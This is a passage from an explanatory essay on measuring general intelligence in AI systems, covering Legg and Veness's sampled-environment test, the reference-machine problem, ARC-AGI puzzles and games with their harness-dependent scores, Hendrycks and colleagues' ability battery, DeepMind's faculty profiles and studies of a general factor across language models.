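In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness found a way to avoid computing K. If a computer writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs appear more often and nobody has to find the shortest one. Legg and Veness sampled programs in a tiny programming language and used each one as an environment. They limited how long the program could compute on each turn and how many turns the agent got. The agent's score, which they called its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, was its average reward over the sample.

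They tried this on an agent that acted at random, several simple learning programs, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of Hutter's theoretically ideal agent. The more sophisticated agents generally scored higher, as the theory predicts. This is modest convergent evidence, since the scores agreed with what experts already thought of the programs. But every agent was narrow by today's standards, so the experiment couldn't show how the test would score a general one.

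Ondřej Vadinský repeated the work in a 2018 paper. His scores for the simpler learners matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Legg and Veness had reported that the results hardly depended on how many actions or observations the agents had. Vadinský agreed about observations but found that the number of actions made some difference. He judged the test reliable on the whole, though sensitive to its settings, and noted that the differences between agents were small. One possible reason is that the sampled environments were too simple, since short random programs seldom do anything very interesting.

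A bigger problem had already appeared when people took a similar test. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test of José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which the AGI Society lists among the proposed measures of general intelligence, also uses computer-generated interactive environments and adapts to agents of different speeds and levels. In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, built a prototype in which the player moved between connected cells while two other objects moved around, one leaving rewards and the other penalties. They gave the exercises to a group of people and to Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has tended to bring in each situation.

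The people and the program got similar scores, although the people had general intelligence and the program plainly didn't. This is strong evidence against treating the scores as a measure of general intelligence. A good score would have been about as likely from a system without general intelligence as from one with it, so its likelihood ratio would have been close to 1.

The researchers treated the result as a reason to question the test, including its distribution of environments. In a small abstract world, people can't use much of what they know, while a program can do fine by tabulating rewards. Harder environments or longer sessions might well have separated their scores. But a tester who made such changes would be adjusting the test until people outscored the program, and the measure would no longer be independent of human preferences.

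### How the weights decide the winner

In an invented example of how much depends on the weights, agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.3 in a trading game, while agent B earns 0.5 in the maze and 0.6 in the trading game. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze is two bits long and the shortest for the trading game is three. On another machine with different built-in instructions, the maze takes four bits and the trading game takes two.

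| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of trading game | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.263 | 0.200 |
| Second | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.131 | 0.181 |

A is more intelligent on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent has changed. A ranks higher whenever the maze's weight is more than three quarters of the trading game's. The weights would not affect the ranking only if one agent did at least as well as the other in every environment.

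Kolmogorov complexity (K) is supposed to be fairly independent of the reference machine. If each of two machines can simulate the other with a program of at most *c* bits, their values of K differ by at most *c*. That difference hardly matters for a very long file. In the intelligence measure, though, K is in the exponent, so a 20-bit difference can multiply the weight of an environment by about a million.

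Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable agent, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which its score comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. On this machine, one particular environment has an extremely short program and therefore nearly all the weight. That environment rewards any agent as long as it acts exactly as the foolish agent would, and ends all rewards forever after one departure from that behaviour. Leike and Hutter also showed that Hutter's own ideal agent can score close to the minimum with an unlucky choice of machine. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

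A tester who uses an ordinary programming language will probably avoid machines this perverse, but that doesn't give the tester a reason to prefer one ordinary machine over another. The choice can still matter, because in the maze example a difference of a few bits was enough to change the winner.

Goertzel raised this objection to compound tests in 2011, and Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that it applies even to the measure that seemed to leave the least room for choice. So anyone who designs a test from sampled tasks has to justify the choice of tasks.

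### Chollet's definition and the grid puzzles

François Chollet chose a much smaller collection and defended it by reference to people. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* turns his definition of intelligence, skill-acquisition efficiency, into a formula. Very roughly, each task contributes

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system practised, priors are the knowledge that came built in, and experience is what it learned from practice.

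The formula still requires someone to choose the tasks and decide how much weight to give each one. Chollet addresses this by aiming for human-like intelligence and testing it with tasks that require only knowledge practically everyone has.

He published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of these puzzles, and about 300 seconds to solve one from the harder second version, released in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that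 each puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two untrained people.

The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles remained difficult for longer than most benchmarks. In 2020, the best program in a public contest solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models then grew enormously but still did poorly until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which worked through problems step by step before answering. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark to pinpoint this change when it happened. This is useful discriminant evidence, even though it comes from the people who made the test, because scores on a knowledge benchmark would have risen steadily as the models were trained on more text.

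By 2026, however, ARC Prize believed that the scores on both sets were partly due to training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, a new puzzle rarely differs much from those used in training. As evidence, ARC Prize cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the puzzles as grids of integers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC assigns to those integers.

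Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this if they resemble the public ones. The anonymous commenter had identified this weakness 15 years earlier by telling Goertzel that every problem belongs to some abstract category.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out how the game works and what the goal is, and then plan a way to reach it. The games wait for each move, so fast reflexes don't help.

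Designers at ARC Prize's game studio could use only what they call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry and the fact that some things act on purpose. They avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions like green for "go". To check novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This is a more modest use of Kolmogorov's idea, to check that the sample is varied. Laird and colleagues said the field lacked a measure of how much tasks differ, and this test partly supplies one.

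The designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, to rule out lucky wins, with some leniency for the easy opening levels. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private: ARC Prize uses them to test models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and are used for the annual contest. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind, so that training on games similar to the public ones would help less.

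The scoring follows Chollet's interest in efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the level score is

S = (h / a)².

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level therefore gets 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a machine plays a game with six levels. It matches the baseline on levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, takes twice as many actions on level 4, and never finishes level 6. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5) / 21, or about 57%. If the scoring ignored efficiency, the machine would get 15/21, or about 71%.

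A machine can score up to 115% on a level by beating the baseline, but no more than 100% on a game as a whole. It can therefore get 100% on a game without getting 100% on every level. In a game with six levels, for example, it could score 50% on the first level and 115% on all the others and still get 100% overall.

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this excludes internal computation, so a machine may think for an hour or simulate thousands of moves before it presses a key. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that time, computing power, data and risk are also resources, and calls it an opinionated decision to reduce them all to one number. Chollet's definition divides by priors and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only the experience gained within the game, not what the machine learned beforehand.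 The designers try to control for earlier knowledge by choosing games in which it shouldn't help.

### What "human" means in the scores

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which is true in the sense that at least two people finished each one. A typical person may still be unable to finish all of them, or even most.

For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, members of the public in San Francisco spent 90-minute sessions playing games they had never seen before. ARC Prize reports 458 participants in that account and 486 in its paper. In the results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. ARC Prize dropped or revised games that were too hard. With about ten players per game, though, a low bar for keeping a game lets in some difficult ones. If only one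 person in five could solve a game, at least two of ten players would still solve it about 62% of the time.

The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. ARC Prize had originally used the second-best player, but found that this rewarded luck. In the forum post *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 objected that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed, and accused ARC Prize of arranging the metric to make people look good and machines look bad.

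The accusation of bad faith seems unfair, since the foundation explained its method and released the public data. But the objection is right that a score of 100% doesn't represent an average person. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. In March, ARC Prize was comparing frontier models below 1% with people at "100%". The gap was real, but it would have been roughly half as large using the average tester's score.

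Even 48% may be too low an estimate of what people can do. Participants received $115 to $140 for turning up and only $5 for each game they finished. The median failed attempt lasted less than six minutes, so some participants had probably just given up.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the semi-private games in September 2026. The scores differed because of the harness, which had been disputed since the benchmark's release.

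At first, ARC Prize gave models hardly any harness. It told the model in the prompt that it was playing a game and should try to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The foundation worried that people would build their own understanding of the games into a harness, which is again the problem of programmed knowledge. It had some evidence of this from a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on three of the public games. The harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another, the model scored 0% with or without it.

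In July, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores used the same settings for everyone to keep the comparison fair.

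When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with both a Standard harness, which kept only the model's notes, and a Provider Adapter, which also kept its reasoning and compressed long conversations. The full results also varied with the amount of reasoning the testers asked for.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
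| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. At the same level, the gap is between 36 and 81 percentage points. Extra effort makes almost no difference with the adapter but usually helps a great deal in the Standard harness. A plausible explanation is that a model with no memory of its earlier thoughts has to reconstruct them on every move, and more effort lets it reconstruct more.

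The Standard score therefore measures how well Astra can learn a game if it has to write down everything it will need later, while the adapter score measures how well it learns with the memory OpenAI designed for it. The Standard score allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under the Standard conditions.

The adapter seems the fairer choice for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next without relying on notes. The adapter also avoids the problem that worried ARC Prize in March, since keeping a model's reasoning adds no information about the games. Zeng and colleagues' harness instructs the model to write the rules as a program, which is closer to outside help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with their system, though it reran the weaker games and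 kept the better result.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the harness too much credit, the opposite mistake from quoting only the 99.9%. The harness explains the gap between Astra's two scores, but not the gap between Astra and earlier models. In the Standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. Even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra got nearly everything right on the harder ones. Comparing July's 7.8% with September's 99.9% is misleading because both the model and the harness had changed.

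### Better than the median player

In the run that scored 98.6%, which used the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games, but it accepted that Astra had overtaken the human baseline.

The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so the comparison, if anything, understates how well Astra did relative to people. Astra may have outperformed the average tester even in the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7%. The average tester scored about 48% on easier games.

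Astra cost far more per game than people did. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus for a win. The result therefore depends heavily on counting actions, because people would have won easily if the score had measured dollars. However, costs like Astra's tend to fall quickly, and a wage is a poor measure of how hard a brain works.

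It is also unclear which ability the score measures. ARC Prize wanted the games to test reasoning, and argued that perception couldn't be what held models back because Opus 4.6 solved some games once it had the right harness. But the Duke harness let the model run its own code on its record of what it had seen, and that code can do some of the work of perception. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* states the rival view that "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". People saw a coloured picture, while the models received the grid as text. If perception was the main obstacle, the low scores in the spring were weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they seemed.

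### Why a perfect score is not proof

Other models soon caught up, and which one led depended on the harness. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, both from November. In the Standard harness, according to Faisal, Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra has 70.3%. The two models swap places, as the invented agents did, but here the games stay the same and only the memory changes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% to 49.8%.

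ARC Prize had said from the start that saturating the benchmark, or scoring so high that it no longer separates the best systems, wouldn't prove that anyone had achieved AGI. By ARC Prize's definition, an AGI could learn everything that people can learn to do, and would learn it just as efficiently. The games test a tiny part of that range of skills. All its games have the same format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite way to win. Someone starting a new job at a hospital, by contrast, may find that the goals conflict, that the same action has different results on different days, and that nobody can say exactly when a task is finished.

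A high score is therefore at most a necessary condition for AGI, which is consistent with how the foundation used the scores. It took the low results in March as evidence that AGI hadn't arrived, but declined to take the high results in September as evidence that it had. The foundation should still have been more careful about the negative conclusion, because a model can also fail when the harness deletes its reasoning.

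The series has another limitation as a measure of partial progress. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its purpose as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and says that new versions are necessary because the gap keeps moving. Suppose a machine matches people at 95 out of 100 kinds of task. A designer looking for tasks that people can do and machines can't will build the next test from the other five, and the machine will score close to zero. It would score about 95% on a random sample of all 100. Both scores are correct, but the low one shows where the machine is weak and almost nothing about how far it is from AGI.

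ARC-AGI-4 will follow the same method. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027 and to aim it at the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with a new idea instead of applying a known one. If the leading models score 2% on it, that will be a good reason to doubt that they can invent things as people do, but it won't mean that they are 2% of the way to AGI.

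## Batteries of cognitive abilities

A test designer can decide which abilities matter before looking at what machines can do, instead of building tests from tasks that machines still fail. Psychologists already have lists of human abilities. They measure these abilities with batteries, which are sets of tests that each target a different ability.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, uses one of these lists to give AI systems a percentage score. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores tend to correlate. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into a set of ten, each worth ten points. A system with all 100 points would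 match a well-educated adult and count as an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
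| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 for everything else, for a total of 57%. (An earlier version put the total at 58%.) The paper's website lists no later models, so these scores don't show where the leading systems of late 2026 stand.

Aguilera Briones points out an advantage of taking the list from psychology: the theory fixes it in advance, so evaluators can't drop hearing because a model they favour can't process sound. But the battery is broad only in that it covers ten areas. It doesn't test how well a system copes with unfamiliar conditions. A system could earn most of its points on kinds of task it had been trained on extensively, so Chollet's objection to measuring performance still applies.

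### How the battery awards points

Each of the ten abilities is divided into smaller ones worth a few points each, and much of the marking is all or nothing. For common sense, a model earns two points if it scores more than 85% on one public benchmark and more than 80% on another, and none if it just misses. Science is marked using Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at secondary school. A model earns one point for a top grade in physics, chemistry or biology and another point for a top grade in a second of these subjects, but a top grade in the third adds nothing.

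Hendrycks and colleagues keep some of the material private, including two sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern. A model gets no points for the picture version if it does worse than the median person, one point if it beats the median, and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. A version in words is worth another two points.

For many other abilities, the paper gives only sample questions. To test long-term memory, for example, the tester might ask for the ending of a novel draft that the model read the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade the answers, and accept that different graders may reach different totals. Readers can then decide whether a grader's judgement seems reasonable. This approach lets testers use the best questions available at the time, so the battery should stay useful longer than a fixed benchmark.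 But it also makes the scores less reliable. Two careful graders could easily disagree by a few points, and the published totals come without a margin of error.

Some of the sample questions don't clearly require the ability they are meant to test. In one, the tester shows the model the film *Wicked* and asks who took credit for making a character levitate. A model that had read a plot summary could answer without watching the film. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to catch memorised answers, but that wouldn't help here, and the tester would instead need a film that nobody has written about.

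The tester must also judge what help to allow. GPT-5 can keep a lot of text in its prompt and look things up on the internet, which often makes up for its lack of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as memory. They argue that long prompts are expensive and stop working when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. That is a sensible reason to score GPT-5's long-term memory at zero, but it depends partly on current engineering, and engineers may find cheaper ways to give a model the same help.

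Weighting the abilities equally is another choice. In people, reasoning about new problems strongly predicts performance on other tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that this holds for machines, so they give reasoning no extra weight. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of knowledge, language and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 66%, and halving it would lower the score to 50%. The score also depends on how the list divides abilities. Treating the storage and retrieval of memories as one ability, as Google DeepMind does, would raise GPT-5's score to 61%.

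### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

A high total score can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage, so a form of amnesia would impair its functioning. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the total itself. The ordinary average assumes that excellence in one area can compensate for failure in another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages called power means. If a system's scores on *n* abilities are s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, then

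AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As *p* keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a system scores 80% on nine abilities. The table shows how its total depends on the tenth.

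| Score on tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 72% | 52% | 9% |
| 10% | 73% | 65% | 47% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The missing ability barely lowers the arithmetic mean. It lowers the geometric mean more, but most of that drop comes when the score for that ability falls from 1% to 0%, a difference that few tests could detect reliably. All-or-nothing marking makes this worse, because a model that narrowly misses every pass mark gets exactly zero.

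Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which is why the paper lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16% even though the model scored zero for storing memories. Using one thousandth instead would raise the mean to 31%, and using one trillionth would lower it to 4%. Fourati suggests treating the replacement value as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no test in the battery is nearly sensitive enough to detect a millionth.

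To avoid choosing a single value of *p*, Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1:

AGI score = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

GPT-4 gets 7% on this measure and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. As evidence that the stricter scores are more realistic, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and that GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard set of reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't equivalent, and with so many hard benchmarks, at least one is likely to give a score close to any given number.

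The choice of average reflects an assumption about how abilities work together. With the arithmetic mean, a tester assumes that ten extra points in mathematics fully make up for ten lost points in memory. Someone who believes in cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that strong components achieve little when others are missing, should prefer an average that penalizes low scores more. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which also suggests a stricter average than the one they use.

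No single rule for combining scores suits all ten abilities. A deaf adult could lose every point for auditory processing, which would make the geometric mean zero even though the person has general intelligence. Being unable to form any new memories would be a much more serious gap. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A better rule might set a minimum for the few abilities that nothing else can replace, and average the rest. Testers would then have to show which abilities those are, for instance by checking whether a system with good notes can do a month's work without storing memories of its own.

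### Profiles instead of a total

Google DeepMind's framework does not combine its ten faculties into a single score. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions (which include planning and resisting impulses). The last two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

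The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate the faculty as far as possible. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a representative sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

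The human sample is the main improvement on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, which relies heavily on pass marks for existing benchmarks. A percentile also has a clearer meaning than a point total. But Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, and most people would fail this standard too. If human scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, about the usual figure for human tests, only one person in eleven beats the median on all ten. A machine that falls slightly short on one faculty could therefore still have a profile much like an ordinary person's, so testers should compare it with the complete profiles of individual people as well as with the median on each faculty.

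The tests that existed when DeepMind published the framework were not enough to produce a full profile. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests of other faculties were public. The profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems.

To fill the gaps, DeepMind held a competition in March and April 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Burnell and colleagues invited tests of the four neglected faculties and of executive functions, offered $200,000 in prizes, and planned to announce the results on June 1. One entrant explains in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) that DeepMind held the competition because existing benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning. Entrants could try their tests on leading models. But even a winning test would need a representative human sample, which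 is expensive, before anyone could use its results in a profile.

### The general factor

If the ten abilities are distinct in machines, scores on tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly across models than scores on tests of different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores can't confirm this because they cover only two models, and two points always lie on a straight line, whether or not the tests measure the same ability. Other researchers have looked for this pattern in larger collections of benchmark results.

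They borrow their method from the study of people. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor lies behind this pattern. One way to estimate its strength is to find the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation among test-takers as possible, known as the first principal component. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, this component accounts for

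(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the total variation. Ten tests with correlations of 0.5 give 55%, while ten unrelated tests give only 10%. In studies of people, the figure is usually between 40% and 60%.

A general factor is a property of a group. It shows that the same test-takers tend to score higher than the rest on different tests, but not how good any of them are. A class of seven-year-olds can have as strong a general factor as a group of professors, and a group of weak language models can have a stronger one than either. So a strong general factor among models doesn't show that any of them is an AGI.

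*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a very strong general factor in the models' test scores. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed those that seemed too similar, and analysed the scores of the remaining 591 on 12 tests. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

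The rest of the predicted structure did not appear. Ilić and Gignac had sorted the tests into four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. A statistical model with these four abilities under a general factor gave impossible results, including negative variances. The statistical model that fitted had a general factor and only one smaller factor, which combined reading with knowledge. This agrees with Desai and colleagues' finding that benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge rank AI models in much the same way.

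The results are not enough to conclude that machines lack the human abilities. Two of the three reasoning tests consisted of mathematics problems, so the study had little chance of finding a separate reasoning ability. Reading and knowledge are also hard to separate in people. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two correlated at 0.91. Because the battery had no tests of vision, short-term memory or speed, they called what they found "artificial general ability" and not AGI.

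### Did the general factor fall?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the general factor over time. Its data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing. One analysis used four benchmarks of academic knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards.

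Krakauer's explanation is that laboratories had been taking the same approach, training ever larger models on ever more text, and then began to specialise. Some built models that reason at length before answering, while others concentrated on programming or tool use. If he is right, models were becoming less general in Spearman's sense while their scores on almost all tests rose.

The fall from 92% to 64% is weak evidence because it compares eight models with four. With four models, the first component has to account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Krakauer himself says that the data are too few to confirm a second factor. He has better evidence for a smaller fall, from 92% to 77%, on five benchmarks with seven models in each period. When he pooled models from all periods on the original four benchmarks, the first component still accounted for more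 than 90% of the variation.

Even the smaller fall may be a result of higher scores rather than real specialisation. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are largely luck, so the benchmark correlates less with others. This would weaken the general factor even if a single ability still explained most of what the models could do. Harder benchmarks would help to separate the two explanations.

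Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks then became negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. He interprets this as evidence that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. When all five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, as they did here, removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores, and a model's scores can't all be above its own average. With five benchmarks, the average correlation would be about −0.25 even without any trade-offs between skills.

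Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated after the subtraction, as did school arithmetic and programming. The subtraction doesn't force those pairings, so they are some evidence of separate abilities, though from only 19 models.

### Why the scores rise together

In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Release date could have a similar effect on language models, since newer ones tend to be better at everything. Krakauer checked this by removing a steady upward trend from the scores on each benchmark. On the five-benchmark set, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. So the passage of time explains part of the general factor, but much of it remains.

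Ilić and Gignac also found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so size accounts for about 29% of the variation in that factor among models. Scores on the factor rose fastest up to roughly ten billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Shared training is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a company that buys better data may improve its model's results in law, medicine and history at the same time. Companies also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and a company with more money can prepare for all of them. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. A pupil who studies harder than everyone else will probably do better in every subject without learning a new one any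 faster.

Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Spearman suspected that something like mental energy caused the correlations. Godfrey Thomson replied that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores would correlate because different tests use some of the same ones. Both theories predict positive correlations, so finding them can't settle the question. Researchers have never been able to raise people differently on purpose to find out, but they could train models of the same size on different texts and see how much of the general factor remains.

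### When a machine takes a human test

Tests such as Raven's matrices have many critics even when they are used on people, as the computer scientist Amelia Hardy points out in Science News. Giving them to machines adds another problem, because the same question may require a different ability from a machine than from a person.

In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of working memory, the test-taker is given a list such as "Apple, 9, Truck, 3, Lamp, 6" and must say which number came after "Truck". A person who has heard the list must hold it in mind, but a language model still has the text in its prompt, so it is closer to a person who can look back at the page. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text. Finding the right item takes some ability, but probably not the one that limits how well people do on the test.

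Speed has a similar problem. A person's reaction time reflects something about their nervous system, while a model's also depends on the company's hardware and the internet connection. DeepMind left speed out of its ten faculties for this reason, although it recommends measuring speed separately. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also doubt that working memory and processing speed reveal much about machines. They object to factor analysis too, because the factors it finds depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are included. In Krakauer's results, for example, the strength of the general factor changed with the period and the set of benchmarks.

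They start instead with the questions. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject or an understanding of other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble moved while they were away might need level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for arithmetic. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then estimated the abilities of 15 other models from how their success rates fell as the demands rose. These estimates don't depend on which other models are in the study.

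On these scales, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning improved in models that worked through problems step by step. Some of the overlap between the two in earlier studies may therefore have come from benchmarks that demand both at once. Most benchmarks lack evidence that their scores predict performance on new questions, but these ratings predicted whether a model would get a particular new question right, and did so better than rival methods, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

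Scores that predict answers to test questions may not predict whether a machine can learn a job. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance. For memory, they could have several systems work for a month on projects whose details keep changing, then compare the results with the systems' scores for storing memories. If systems that score zero do as well as the others by keeping good notes, the zero is weak evidence of how close they are to AGI, and a formula that lets it cancel their other scores is wrong.

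## Arguing from informal judgement

Experiments like that month-long comparison take time and money, and people who build, fund or report on AI have to form a view before the results come in. They then rely on informal judgement, which is assessment without a fixed scoring rule. Researchers have defended such judgements in several ways, and most of these defences support some conclusion, though often a weaker one than the people using them want.

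### Following your own intuition

In the comments under Goertzel and Wigmore's article, Goertzel gave his opinion of the Hutter Prize and then commented on intuition. He wrote that, after a point, researchers have to "go with our own understandings to motivate our work".

This is hard to fault as a reason for working on something. Nobody could start a ten-year project if they first had to prove that it would succeed, and a field probably does better when its members try different things. A researcher can sensibly spend years on a design with a 5% chance of working if success would matter enough. But the researcher's willingness to do so is no reason for anyone else to think the chance is higher than 5%.

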